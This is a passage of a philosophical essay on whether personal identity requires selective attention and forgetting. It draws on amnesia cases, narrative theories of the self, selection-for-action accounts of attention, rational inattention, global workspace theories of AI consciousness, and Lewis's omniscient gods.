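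This argument supports a limit on *whose* memories a person has, not a need to forget one's own. Nora never had access to her friend's experiences, so she didn't have to forget them or filter them out. She could keep every memory of her own life, and the two women's memories would be just as separate. Forgetting could help a being that had already taken in other people's memories, but only if it lost those memories, and it could still keep all of its own.

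The being might not need to forget anything, because a memory theorist can add a condition about how memories are caused. For example, the theorist could require that a memory be stored in the same brain that had the experience. Copying Nora's memories into another being then wouldn't make that being Nora.

The being might still struggle to tell which past was its own, but it would have some clues. If it remembered the same moment from opposite sides of a room, at most one of those memories could come from its own eyes. If it has a body, only one of the lives it remembers is the history of that body. It might guess wrong, but a person can be mistaken about their past without ceasing to exist.

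### What amnesia leaves intact

If a person persists through direct memory, severe amnesia could end the person while the body lives on. No test can measure numerical identity, but researchers can find out what survives memory loss, which helps us judge whether that conclusion is believable.

K.C., a Canadian man, lost the ability to recall any event from his life after a motorcycle accident in 1981, when he was 30. He kept much of his general knowledge and many facts about himself. The psychologist Endel Tulving asked him twice which personality traits described him, and asked his mother the same question about him. K.C.'s answers agreed with each other, and with his mother's, roughly three-quarters of the time. The accident had changed his personality, and his answers fit the man he had become. He had apparently learned what he was now like without being able to remember any of the events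 he learned it from.

In a later experiment, K.C. chose between smaller amounts of money now and larger amounts after a delay. He discounted the delayed amounts about as much as other people do, although he couldn't imagine events in his own future. Locke describes the self as concerned for its own happiness, and K.C.'s choices suggest that he still had some of this concern. But the money was hypothetical, so his choices are limited evidence of how much he cared.

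The philosopher Carl Craver, who worked on that experiment, argues in *A Preliminary Case for Amnesic Selves* (2012) that people without episodic memory can still be selves. His main concern is whether they can be moral agents. A new person could be a moral agent too, so his argument doesn't show that K.C. was numerically the same person as before the accident. Still, it would be strange to tell K.C.'s mother that her son had ceased to exist in 1981 and that someone else now knew his address and lived with his family. K.C. also couldn't form new episodic memories, so the direct-memory theory has the even stranger consequence that a new person replaced him every time he forgot what he had just been doing.

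Parfit's chains give a more plausible result. They include intentions and character as well as episodic memory, and a defender could add skills and factual knowledge. But K.C.'s personality changed too, so it isn't obvious that his chain was strong enough at the time of the accident, and the theory has no definite threshold for how strong it must be.

The British musician Clive Wearing lost even more of his memory after a brain infection in 1985. In tests, he could repeat back a normal number of digits but retained almost nothing after a delay. He could still read music, play the piano and conduct, and he greeted his wife with joy whenever she came into the room. In his diary he wrote over and over that he was now awake for the first time, and he crossed out earlier entries saying the same. When people showed him those entries, he recognized his handwriting but denied that he had been conscious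 when he wrote them.

Wearing disowned what he couldn't remember, which sounds like Locke's theory, but he thought that he had been unconscious, not that somebody else had been living in his body. His claim to have just woken up for the first time assumes that he existed before he woke. His amnesia far more obviously damaged his ability to tell the story of his life, which concerns narrative identity.

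The case of EP, an 85-year-old Californian, is a real version of Reid's story with the gap in a different place. According to National Geographic's *He remembers nothing. She remembers everything*, a brain infection destroyed his ability to form new memories and erased his existing ones back to about 1960. Earlier memories, such as his service in the merchant marine, survived. Presumably he also remembered the merchant marine in 1970, before the infection. By Locke's test, EP at 85 and EP in 1970 are then both the same person as the young sailor, and so the same person as each other. But EP at 85 remembers nothing of 1970, so the test also implies that they are not the same person.

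In 2015 Daniela Palombo, Brian Levine and colleagues described three adults with severely deficient autobiographical memory, which is roughly the opposite of HSAM. The three had no known brain injury and lived normal daily lives, but said they had never been able to relive past events. In interviews about their past, they recalled fewer details of events, especially visual details, and brain recordings lacked the usual signs of vivid recollection. Their other learning and memory were largely normal.

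These three people know their own past roughly as most of us know that we had a third birthday party. On a theory that requires episodic memory, they would have little or no past of their own. A defender of the theory could let factual knowledge count instead, but Nora's friend can also know that Nora was at the party without being Nora. It is more reasonable to conclude that someone can remain the same person without being able to relive their past. Three cases are enough for this argument, as long as these people's recollection really is as poor as it seems.

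### Persons as organisms

Animalists, including the philosopher Eric Olson, think that each of us is a human organism and lasts as long as that organism does, so our survival does not depend on memory. Locke said something similar about the same *man*, but animalists deny that there is also a person with a different lifespan.

Animalists' main argument is that the human animal sitting in your chair has a working brain and therefore thinks. You are the only thinker in the chair, so you must be that animal. Anyone who says that you are something else has to explain either why the animal can't think or why there are two thinkers in one chair.

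According to animalism, K.C., Wearing and EP all survived their amnesia because the same organism went on living. Animalism also implies that we were once embryos, which had nothing to remember. On this view, remembering and forgetting make no difference to whether a human being persists. Selective attention doesn't either, since an organism can stay alive in a dreamless sleep or a coma.

The view is less convincing about another of Locke's cases, in which a prince's soul enters the body of a cobbler and brings all the prince's memories with it. Locke thought everyone could see that the result would be the same person as the prince but the same man as the cobbler. An animalist has to say that the cobbler is still there and now falsely believes he was a prince. Many people find this hard to accept, which is the main reason to keep memory or some other psychological link in a theory of identity.

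Animalism also doesn't apply to everything that might have a mind. Locke's angels have no organism, so if one could persist over time, something else would have to explain how. One candidate is Reid's immaterial substance, which would stay the same whether or not the angel forgot anything.

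## Whether a life story requires leaving things out

If animalists are right, K.C. survived his accident no matter how much he forgot. His mother might still have wondered who he had become, which is a question about narrative identity. In *The Constitution of Selves*, Schechtman (2018, first published 1996) points out that an amnesiac and a confused adolescent can both ask "Who am I?" and mean different things. The adolescent wants to know what they value and what sort of person they are.

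The claim that personal identity requires selective attention and forgetting is strongest when identity means what an adolescent wants to know in asking "Who am I?" Many philosophers think the answer to that question takes the form of a story, and stories leave things out.

### Three accounts of the narrative self

In an essay in a collection edited by David Wood, the philosopher Paul Ricoeur starts from Aristotle's idea of a plot and uses the word "emplotment" for turning many incidents into one story. Unlike a list of incidents, which can go on forever, a plot leads to an ending and includes only the incidents that help the story along. Ricoeur thinks we also understand our lives this way. For example, a patient brings a psychoanalyst scraps of dreams and old conflicts, and together they try to draw from them a story that is easier to understand and bear.

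Ricoeur uses "self" to mean something between a jumble of events and a substance that never changes. He says we can become the narrator and hero of our own story, but not its author. He separates selfhood from sameness, and thinks most of the recent work on personal identity confuses the two. Ricoeur responds to Parfit's claim that identity isn't what matters by asking *to whom* it doesn't matter.

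In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, Dennett (1992) compares the self to a chair's center of gravity. The center of gravity has no mass or color, and you won't find it by taking the chair apart, but it helps you predict when the chair will tip over. Dennett thinks a self is a similar abstraction that we use to make sense of other people and ourselves. He imagines a machine with no consciousness that writes a novel beginning "Call me Gilbert". If the machine gets wheels and a camera, and Gilbert's adventures start to match its own, we will find it natural to treat the machine as Gilbert, even though no part inside it is Gilbert.

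For Schechtman, a self is a person with a character who can take responsibility for what they do. Metapsychology's review of her book, *The Constitution of Selves*, quotes her view that people become selves by "organizing one's experience according to an implicit narrative". Because the narrative can be implicit, people don't have to recite it.

These differences affect who has to select what the story includes. For Ricoeur and Schechtman, the person living the life does this, while for Dennett, observers can do some of it. On his account, a being that told no story about itself might still have a self if others could best explain its behavior by treating it as a single character.

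### From selecting to forgetting

The argument for the identity claim is short:

1. A lasting self is a story of a life, or depends on one.
2. Every story of a life leaves some of that life out.
3. So a being that leaves nothing out has no lasting self.

In *Memory, History, Forgetting*, Ricoeur supports the second premise by saying that we can't recount everything because we can't recall everything. That reason wouldn't apply to a being with total recall, but his account of plot gives a better one. A complete record of Nora's life would be a list, and it would become a story only when someone picked out the events that contributed to an outcome.

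The 2026 essay *The Edit That Makes Us* gives a popular version of the argument that goes further. It argues that a usable self depends on compression, and that Borges's Funes has no self because he has an archive of everything and no story built from it. It also warns that devices that record our whole lives may put us in the same position. The short argument leads to this conclusion about memory only if we add the premise that people have to forget whatever they leave out.

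Suppose a biographer inherits forty boxes of a composer's papers. She reads every page, remembers all of it and writes a life of 200 pages. She leaves out the laundry bills, most of the dinners and a dull correspondence about a piano, but she keeps the boxes. When a reader asks about the composer's quarrel with his sister, she goes back to a letter she had left out and rewrites a chapter for the second edition. If she had burned the papers she didn't use, the first edition would have been no better, and she couldn't have written the new chapter.

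The same is true if the composer writes the book himself, since he can leave the piano out of his memoirs and still remember it perfectly well. The biographer's papers aren't lost while their boxes are closed, even if nobody could write with every page in view.

*The Edit That Makes Us* says that Funes has no story because a story requires deciding that some events matter more than others. A person can decide this and keep every memory, so the essay nearly concedes that a life story doesn't require forgetting. It also says that several people with HSAM find it harder to say what their lives have been about, but it cites no study, and researchers have hardly examined the question.

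Ricoeur himself doesn't think that a story requires the past to disappear. Like Basu, he distinguishes erased memories from inaccessible ones. He sides with Freud and Bergson, whom he calls "the two advocates of the unforgettable", in thinking that what we have lived through may survive in full. His examples of "strategies of forgetting" in stories are cutting events, shifting the emphasis and showing the characters in a different light, all of which a storyteller with a perfect memory can do. Waldenfels (2019) complains in *Paul Ricœur* that Ricoeur gave too little weight to forgetting in narratives.

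Forgetting can also spoil a story. Ricoeur's patient has trouble telling one partly because he or she cannot recall some repressed memories. Dennett imagines the novelist John Updike writing a new book about the youth of his character Rabbit Angstrom without rereading the first one. Updike might forget what he wrote and put Rabbit in two places at once.

Walker (2023), in *A Phenomenology of Forgetting*, makes a better case that a self needs forgetting. Walker says that someone who thinks of herself as generous has to remember giving up her seat on the bus, but must also have forgotten the times she ignored homeless people asking for change. Only then can she see herself as generous "without qualification". But if she remembers every occasion, she can still think of herself as someone who is usually generous and sometimes looks away. She needs to forget in order to keep a simple and flattering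 picture of herself, but a more complicated one would also give her a sense of who she is.

### How goals control what people recall

Selecting and forgetting might still go together in human beings, even if they don't have to. The most influential account of how people select from their own past is the "self-memory system", which the psychologist Martin Conway developed and set out with Christopher Pleydell-Pearce in 2000. It divides knowledge about one's life into three levels. The broadest covers whole periods, such as the years at a certain job. The next covers general events, such as a vacation or a weekly choir practice, and the lowest contains the sights, sounds and feelings of particular moments. To remember an evening, a person assembles a memory from all three.

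A person's current goals and self-image, which Conway called the "working self", control what that person assembles into a memory. If Nora is thinking of leaving her job, she will more easily recall the evenings when she came home miserable. Conway thought that people soon lose most of the fine detail of a day unless it becomes linked to the broader levels. So his theory includes real forgetting, but the working self mainly controls access to memories that the person still has.

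Rasyid Sanitioso, Ziva Kunda and Geoffrey Fong found evidence of this kind of control in 1990. They led some students to believe that extraversion helps people succeed, and others that introversion does. They then asked the students to recall their own past behavior. The students tended to think first of occasions when they had shown the trait they now wanted to have, and they recalled such occasions faster. The researchers had assigned the students to the two groups at random, so both groups presumably had similar pasts. A few minutes of persuasion changed which memories came to mind, but it is very unlikely to have erased any.

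Dan McAdams studies life stories by asking people to divide their lives into chapters and describe key scenes, such as a high point, a low point and a turning point. In 2001, he and his colleagues analyzed interviews with 74 middle-aged adults and written accounts by 125 students. People who told more "redemption sequences", in which something bad leads to something good, tended to report greater well-being. This is only a correlation, and people who are already happy may find it easier to see the good that came of a bad event.

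A later study by McAdams and colleagues is more relevant to forgetting. Students described ten key scenes from their lives, then did so again three months and three years later. They repeated only 28% of the original scenes after three months and 22% after three years, but the emotional tone and complexity of their accounts stayed fairly stable. The students are unlikely to have forgotten nearly three-quarters of their most important memories in three months, so most had probably just picked other scenes. If so, a life story can keep its tone and complexity when the person picks different events, and they can still remember the events they left out.

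### Whether leaving something out makes it harder to recall

There is some evidence that recalling one thing makes people forget another. In 1994 Michael Anderson, Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork had people study pairs of words, each a category and one of its members, such as "fruit" and "orange". The participants then practiced recalling half the members of half the categories, using hints such as "fruit: or—". Twenty minutes later they tried to recall every pair.

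| Words | Recalled |
| --- | --- |
| Practiced | 74% |
| Not practiced, from a category with no practice | 49% |
| Not practiced, from a category with some practice | 38% |

People who had practiced "orange" were therefore worse at recalling "banana" than if they had practiced no fruits. Psychologists call this retrieval-induced forgetting. In 2004, Amanda Barnier, Lynette Hung and Conway found the same effect in people's memories of their own lives.

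This is the best psychological evidence for the additional premise. Each time Nora tells the story of the party as the night she decided to change careers, the rest of the evening may become harder to recall. Anderson proposes that related memories compete when we try to recall one of them, and that the brain inhibits the competitors. If he is right, the process by which people select memories may itself cause some forgetting.

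But retrieval-induced forgetting often seems to make memories harder to reach without erasing them. Malcolm MacLeod and Neil Macrae found in 2001 that the effect disappeared when they waited 24 hours between the retrieval practice and the test. Other researchers have found it a week later, but even that doesn't prove that the memories are gone. The effect also varies with the material and the type of test. A mind that could go directly to the memory it wanted would have no competing memories to suppress.

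People also seem to forget things that threaten their self-image. Constantine Sedikides and Jeffrey Green (2000) gave people 32 descriptions of behavior, such as keeping a secret or borrowing things without asking. Some imagined that the descriptions were about themselves, and others that they were about a stranger called Chris. Those who imagined themselves were especially bad at recalling unfavorable behavior that bore on traits they cared about, such as trustworthiness. Those who read about Chris did not show this pattern. In 2008 Green, Sedikides and Aiden Gregg found that people could recognize the threatening descriptions they had failed to recall, so the memories must have survived.

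Harry Bahrick and colleagues (1996) tested people's memories of their own pasts instead of descriptions like these. They asked 99 college students for their high school grades and checked the answers against the records. The students correctly recalled 89% of their A's but only 29% of their D's, and most of their mistakes were in their own favor. Self-protection could explain this pattern, but so could guessing. A student who had forgotten everything and guessed "A" each time would get every A right and every D wrong, and "A" would be a sensible guess for a good student.

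Together, these experiments suggest that when people favor some memories over others, they often lose access to the others, at least for a while, but not that people need to lose anything before they can have a story. In the word-pair experiments, people forget after they select, and the example of the biographer shows that people can select without forgetting.

### People who don't live their lives as stories

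The argument's first premise, that a lasting self is or depends on a story, is also open to question. In *Against Narrativity* (2004), Galen Strawson denies both that everyone sees their life as a story and that everyone should. He calls people Diachronic if they naturally think of their present self as something that was there in the more distant past and will be there in the future. Episodic people don't, and Strawson counts himself among them. He remembers falling out of a boat, with the water rushing up to meet him. He knows this happened to the human being he is, but he has no sense that it happened to the *self* who is now remembering it.

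Strawson says that being Episodic has nothing to do with having a poor memory. His examples include Updike, who had a powerful memory but constantly felt that he was just beginning, and Montaigne, who said his memory was grotesquely bad. If Strawson has classified these writers correctly, how much people remember doesn't determine whether they see their lives as stories.

Strawson is a less direct counterexample to the identity claim than he may seem, because he selects and forgets like everyone else and, by his own account, has no lasting self, only a lasting human life. A better counterexample is a type he mentions in passing, the Diachronic person who never looks for a pattern in their life. This person has a sense of a lasting self without a life story. They take it for granted that they are the one who went to a certain school, married and moved to the coast, but they see these events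 only as a sequence. Strawson gives no clear real example, though many unreflective people may be like this.

Mackenzie and Poltera (2010), in *Narrative Integration, Fragmented Selves, and Autonomy*, reply that a truly Episodic life would be terrible. They discuss Elyn Saks's memoir of her schizophrenia. In her first psychotic episode, Saks felt that her "me" had become a haze, that random moments followed one another, and that sights, sounds and thoughts no longer went together. Mackenzie and Poltera take this to be what Episodic experience is like, and object that Strawson offers no way to tell healthy cases from pathological ones.

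The complaint is fair, but the comparison isn't convincing. Saks couldn't hold her experience together from one moment to the next, while Strawson can follow an argument for twenty pages and says only that he doesn't identify with a self in the distant past. Mackenzie and Poltera also mean something less demanding by narrative than he does. They think people need enough integration to make sense of their past, plans and feelings, but don't have to see their lives as stories or unify the whole of them. Strawson might have that much integration. In any case, nothing in Saks's description suggests that her trouble came from remembering too much.

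Other critics doubt how much Strawson can conclude from his report of his own experience. *Spectator to One's Own Life* argues that the life he describes would probably be fragmented and would certainly lack moral integrity. Strawson denies that responsibility depends on feeling that one's present self was there in the past. Lukić (2024) thinks that Strawson's argument limits narrative theories without offering a real alternative.

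### The minimal self

Phenomenologists, who study the structure of experience from the first-person point of view, offer one possible alternative. In 2000 the philosopher Shaun Gallagher contrasted the narrative self with a "minimal self", the self as the immediate subject of an experience, leaving aside its past and future. Dan Zahavi argues that all experience involves a minimal self. When Nora hears music, the hearing is *hers*, even if she isn't thinking about herself. Zahavi adds that she couldn't tell a story about her evening unless she already experienced it as her own, so the narrative self depends on the minimal one.

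The minimal self differs from the selves Strawson believes in. He thinks each stretch of unbroken consciousness contains a distinct mental thing, which lasts about three seconds according to Mackenzie and Poltera. For Zahavi, the minimal self is a feature of how experience is present to someone, not a separate thing.

If Zahavi is right, a being without a story could still be a subject, and it wouldn't have to forget anything. Whether some things would have to be more salient to it than others depends on Watzl's argument about points of view. But the identity claim is about a *lasting* self. Nora experiences tonight's music as hers, and she will experience whatever she hears in ten years as hers, but this alone doesn't make the two experiences belong to one self. Something else has to connect them, which could be a story but could also be memory, character or the life of one organism.

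One can also find stories useful without thinking that they make us who we are. *Stories and Selves* (2024) argues that stories help people grasp a series of events as a whole and offer patterns for future action, but questions whether a self is the hero of a lifelong story. Nora could understand her career change through a story without having a story about the rest of her life.

### False and self-serving stories

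If a self does depend on a story, it matters whether the story has to be true. Dennett says we are all confabulators at times, telling our life stories "with scant attention to the question of truth". He requires the story to be coherent. If the material fits together much better around two characters than around one, he is willing to say the person has two selves.

In *Conceptual and Normative Issues of Memory Enhancement*, Lin (2015) distinguishes whether a person's mental autobiography is consistent at one time, whether it stays consistent over time, and whether it matches what happened. A story can be consistent in both ways without being accurate. For example, Bahrick's students may have told themselves for years that they always did well at school.

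A story can also mislead without containing anything false. The woman in Walker's example could list a hundred true acts of generosity and still be wrong about herself because of what she leaves out. Strawson notes that a good historian selects facts without distorting them. But he suspects that the more people tell their stories, the further they move from the truth, since recalling a memory changes it a little each time.

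In *Morality is nothing but a story we tell ourselves*, Schechtman accepts that people often tell stories that flatter them or cast them as victims. She distinguishes the claim that a moral agent must have a self-narrative from the claim that everything in that narrative is true of the agent. She says an account on which nobody could be wrong about themselves would be in serious difficulty. In her book, she requires the story to fit the basic facts, so a man alive today can't make himself Napoleon by sincerely believing he remembers Waterloo. Mackenzie and Poltera think her requirements are too strict. On their view, someone whose story doesn't meet these requirements may lack autonomy but still have an identity.

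That seems right about ordinary self-deception. The woman who thinks she is always generous has a sense of who she is, and her story affects what she does, since she may give up her seat partly to live up to it. But the story can't make her generous. A self-serving selection can therefore give someone a narrative identity that misdescribes their character. Only a story with almost no connection to the person's actual life would leave it unclear whose story it was.

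*The Edit That Makes Us* proposes instead that identity needs a story the person can be held to, whether or not it is true. But to hold the woman to her story, someone has to remember the people she walked past. If she has forgotten them, she depends on others to correct the story, but if she remembers them and only left them out, she can correct it herself.

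## Whether a mind without limits would still have to select

Someone who remembered everything would still have to choose what to put in the story of their life. But they might not have to attend to some things over others from one moment to the next. If people attend selectively only because their brains can process a limited amount at once, as many psychologists think, a mind with unlimited capacity wouldn't need to.

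### Attention as a response to limited capacity

Broadbent thought that his filter protects listeners from information overload, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Later psychologists, including Daniel Kahneman, compared attention to a limited resource that people divide among tasks. On either view, Nora misses the stranger's story at the party because following it would take capacity she needs for her friend, and she could follow both if she had enough capacity.

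*Imagine No Resources*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, objects that these theories rarely explain why capacity is limited. It also argues that their main evidence, that people do worse when they have more to process, fits models with unlimited capacity too. Suppose a mind checks several sounds for its own name at the same time, each at full speed. Each check takes a random amount of time, 100 milliseconds on average. To conclude that none of four sounds was its name, the mind has to wait for the slowest check, which takes 208 milliseconds on average if the times follow an exponential distribution. The mind gets slower as the number of sounds grows, even though no check takes capacity from the others.

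The article proposes instead that attention selects the information people need for their goals. The brain amplifies some signals and then "normalizes" them, which means dividing each by the total. Three equally strong signals get a third each. If one doubles in strength, it gets a half and the others drop to a quarter each. The division alone causes this drop, without any resource running out. This shows that the data don't require a capacity limit, but not that brains have unlimited capacity, since models with limited capacity can explain the same data.

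### The Many-Many Problem

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Allport and Neumann had already argued in 1987 that attention comes instead from the practical need to connect one target to one response when many connections are possible. This view is known as selection for action.

Wayne Wu's *Attention as Selection for Action* develops the view with an example in which you could kick either a football or a basketball with either leg. You can perform only one of these four kicks at a time, and unless you select one, you won't kick anything. Wu calls this the Many-Many Problem, because an agent with many inputs and many possible responses has to link an input to a response. He argues that you would have to select even if you could process the information for all four kicks at once, because your body still couldn't perform them all.

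When you kick a ball, you also have to select among its properties, since its location, not its color, should guide your foot. Mental acts require selection too. To recall the capital of Germany, you have to use what you know about Germany rather than what you know about France.

Wu doesn't count every kind of selection as attention. A machine that sorts gumballs by size selects, and so does a neuron that responds to only one stimulus. In attention, the *subject* selects something to guide what they do, and in intentional action the subject's intention influences the selection.

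*A dilemma for 'selection-for-action'* objects that Wu must either deny clear cases in which something captures our attention or count many inattentive episodes as attentive. For example, a driver lost in a daydream still steers by the bends in the road, though we would hardly say that he is attending to them. This is a problem for the claim that attention is selection for action, but the argument about unlimited minds needs only the claim that agents have to select. The driver does select on the minimal definition used here, because he gives the bends priority over the billboards, whether or not he notices doing it.

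Aaron Henry asks whether attention is itself an action. If it is, it seems to require an earlier act of attention, and so on forever. If it is only a reflex, the agent seems to play no part in what happens. In a later post (*Wu, Movements of Mind. Post 2*), Wu says that attention is part of an action, not something added to it, which would avoid the regress.

Another objection applies more directly to a mind without limits. *Problems for Selection Problems* (2024) argues that prior causes make some intentional actions inevitable, so the agent has no alternatives to select from. A perfectly informed and rational mind might always be in this position, because it would always do what was best. But even if its act were inevitable, some of its information would guide the act and the rest wouldn't, so some information would still have priority.

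### When information costs nothing

A theory from economics makes the difference between the two views precise. The theory of rational inattention, as Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) explain in *Rational Inattention*, assumes that people can't process all the information available to them but can choose which pieces to attend to. In a standard version, an agent tries to maximize

*E*[*U*] − λ*I*

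where *E*[*U*] is the expected utility of what it does, *I* is the amount of information about the world that its choice reflects, and λ is the price of information. A high λ represents a mind with little capacity to spare. When λ is zero, information is free.

Suppose Nora can go home from the party by bus or by train, and each is equally likely to be faster. Choosing the faster one is worth 1 to her, and choosing the slower one is worth 0. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, show that the best strategy for such an agent is to choose option *i* with probability

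*p*ᵢ exp(*v*ᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ exp(*v*ⱼ/λ)

where *v*ᵢ is what the option is actually worth and *p*ᵢ is how often the agent chooses it overall. Nora has no prior reason to favor either option, so she chooses the faster one with probability exp(1/λ) / (exp(1/λ) + 1). In the table, λ is the price of one "nat", a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.

| λ | Probability of choosing the faster option | Information her choice reflects |
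| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.04 bits |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.47 bits |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.87 bits |
| 0 | 1 | 1 bit |

When information is free, Nora always takes the faster option, but her choice between two options still reflects only one bit. A choice among *n* options can reflect at most log₂ *n* bits, however much the agent knows. An unlimited Nora might know both journey times to the second and the names of the drivers. If the bus takes 23 minutes and the train 31, she takes the bus. She would also have taken it if the bus had taken a minute longer or the driver had had a different name, so nearly everything she knows makes no difference to what she does.

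Adding a third option shows that filtering is different. Suppose walking is the fastest way home 10% of the time, and the bus and the train are each fastest 45% of the time. If exp(1/λ) is 8 or less (λ is at least 0.48), finding out whether walking would be faster is never worth the effort for Nora, so she ignores the possibility and never walks. Economists say that walking is outside her "consideration set". If λ falls below 0.48, she begins to consider walking, and at zero she walks whenever it is fastest.

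The only reason Nora doesn't consider walking in this example is that taking in information requires effort. If it required none, this kind of filtering would disappear. But she would still take only one route home, and only some of her information would determine which. A mind without limits would therefore still have to select in order to act, but it wouldn't have to filter anything out. It could take in the scratches on the seats without letting them affect its choice.

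### An observer that never acts

The argument doesn't apply to a mind that does nothing. A being that saw a harbor from every side at once but never moved, made a decision or tried to remember anything would have no responses to link to what it saw, so it would have no Many-Many Problem.

The observer might be aware of the boats and the gulls together without following any train of thought. Someone could object that a mind has to think, and that thinking about the boats means selecting them over the gulls. A mind with awareness but no train of thought may be very limited, but it isn't obviously impossible, and Wu's argument doesn't rule it out.

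The observer might still attend even if it didn't have to. Jennings, interviewed on Brain Inspired's *BI 153 Carolyn Dicey-Jennings* (2022), says that Wu defines attention by what it is for, while she defines it by who does it. On her view, ranking things by one's interests needn't serve any action. If the observer cared more about boats than gulls, it could attend to the boats. Jennings also says that filtering isn't attention if the subject's interests make no difference to it, so a being that passively received only half the view would be filtering without attending.

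### An agent with many bodies

An agent with enough bodies might also seem to avoid the Many-Many Problem. At the party, it could talk to the friend, listen to the stranger and repair the fridge at once. It would not be limited in the way that having only two legs limits a person with two balls to kick.

But the agent would still have to select the right information for each body. The friend's question would have to guide the mouth that answers her, not the hands inside the fridge. More bodies make this harder because there are more ways to pair targets with bodies. Two balls and two legs allow four pairings, while a hundred targets and a hundred bodies allow 10,000. Some acts also exclude each other no matter how many bodies the agent has, such as telling the friend's secret and keeping it.

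However, this agent might not need an overall order of priority. The fridge could guide one body as fully as the friend guides another, without either mattering more to the agent as a whole. The agent would need to rank them only if they conflicted, for example if noise from the repairs drowned out the conversation.

### Whether acting gives a mind a point of view

Even if an unlimited agent has to select, it may lack the differences of salience that the perspective claim requires, because selection for action doesn't guarantee that anything stands out in experience. Wu thinks such selection can happen unconsciously. A robot lawnmower that steers around a rock uses information about the rock and ignores the color of the grass, but few people would say it has a point of view.

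The lawnmower may lack a point of view simply because it isn't conscious, so a conscious agent is a better test. Suppose Nora had no limits and heard every sound at the party with equal prominence, yet still answered a question from her friend. Her reply would be guided by the question and not by the fridge's hum. On Watzl's theory, a point of view requires a foreground in experience, or at least the ability to have one, and answering the question doesn't by itself put the question in the foreground.

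In people, what guides action is usually also what stands out in experience, but not always. A daydreaming driver follows the bends in the road while the daydream is at the center of his experience. If the two can differ in someone with an ordinary brain, they could presumably differ in a mind without limits.

If having a point of view consists in caring about things, acting is more relevant, because what Nora chooses to respond to shows what matters to her. But on that account, her caring gives her a point of view, and her selective action is only evidence of it.

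### Limited capacity as a sign of consciousness

Researchers who ask whether artificial systems could be conscious also have to decide whether limited capacity matters. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues propose checking systems for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. One such feature, from global workspace theory, is a workspace of limited capacity, which creates a bottleneck and so requires selective attention to control what enters.

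In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache say that the global workspace's bottleneck explains why people who attend to one thing can miss another, such as a person in a gorilla suit. In the same collection, Butlin, Long and two colleagues add that a system may be able to maintain a coherent picture of its situation if the current contents of its workspace influence what enters next.

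*AI Zombies* suggests that the workspace is a good solution for brains with human constraints, but that a less constrained system could feed all its unconscious probabilities directly into its decisions. Such a system would resemble Nora when λ is zero. If the bottleneck is essential to consciousness, the system could be highly intelligent without any experience.

In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* (2026), Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that we could know that the workspace is essential to consciousness. Even if every conscious vertebrate had one, this wouldn't show that every possible conscious being needs one. Octopuses, for example, process much of their information in separate parts of the body. He doesn't think a conceptual argument could settle the matter either, since we can conceive of experience outside the workspace. His objection seems right, so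 the conclusion of *AI Zombies* depends on an assumption that nobody has established.

Most current language models use a design called the transformer, which includes an operation known as "attention". As the model processes a word, this operation compares it with the words before it and gives each of those a weight,

*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

where *s*ᵢ measures how well the stored word matches what the model is looking for. The operation then adds up the stored information in proportion to the weights, somewhat as an exemplar model does. Three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so none of them drops out completely.

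Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues point out in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) that the model computes these weights in parallel, without a bottleneck or any competition for a limited resource. It also runs many such operations side by side with different weights, so no single operation determines what has priority for the whole system. Each one is more like Wu's selective neuron than like a person listening to a friend. The engineering term "attention" is therefore no evidence that a transformer attends to anything in the psychological sense.

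A transformer might still develop something more like attention during training. Chandaria and colleagues discuss a 2026 finding by researchers at Anthropic, who identified a small set of representations inside the language model Claude that it can report and use flexibly in reasoning. About 25 concepts could be active at once. Dehaene and Naccache think this overstates the capacity because many of the concepts overlap, and they mention a later analysis that found about six coherent ideas. Butlin and colleagues worry that the figure could instead understate the capacity, because the method looks for concepts that match items in the model's vocabulary and may miss others.

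Nobody designed this model to have a workspace, which counts against the prediction in *AI Zombies* that artificial systems are unlikely to develop one by accident. A bottleneck may improve performance as well as save resources. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) describes earlier research in which networks performed better when their modules shared a small workspace than when they communicated in pairs. But all these systems have finite size and training, so their bottlenecks may still be a response to limits that an unlimited mind wouldn't have.

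## Whether a mind that knows everything could be someone

Philosophers of religion have long discussed a mind without the limits that any real machine or animal has. Many theists believe that God is omniscient, or all-knowing, and also a person. The debates about what such a mind would be like don't depend on whether God exists.

### Lewis's two gods

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every proposition that is true of their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both gods know this, but neither knows which of the two he is.

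Lewis defines a proposition as a set of possible worlds. Learning a proposition rules out the worlds where it is false, and the gods have already ruled out every world except their own, so they have no propositions left to learn. Yet if the god on the tallest mountain discovered that he lived there, he would know more than before. Lewis concludes that what the god would learn isn't a proposition. The god would "self-ascribe" a property, which means taking himself to have it. Lewis calls such knowledge *de se*, Latin for "about oneself".

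The philosopher John Perry, in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, shows why this kind of knowledge matters for action. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper, stopped, and fixed the sack. His new belief, "I am making a mess", explains why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believed that he was John Perry, and stating that belief requires the word "I" again. "Now" works the same way. A professor who has known all morning that a meeting starts at noon gets up only when he realizes that it starts now.

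Perry calls such words essential indexicals because no name or description can replace them in the explanation. Some philosophers have since denied that any exist, but Perry (2022) maintains in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* that they do, at least in the sense he intended.

If Lewis and Perry are right, a mind could know all the facts about a world without knowing which of the world's inhabitants it is. But the gods don't have to forget anything to find out. When the god on the tallest mountain learns where he lives, he adds to what he already knows.

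Lewis also discusses how someone might solve this problem, using Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens can read his own biography and a detailed description of the library without learning who or where he is. But he can also see his surroundings. If he learns from the books that only Rudolf Lingens, on the sixth floor, has exactly this view, he can conclude that he is Lingens.

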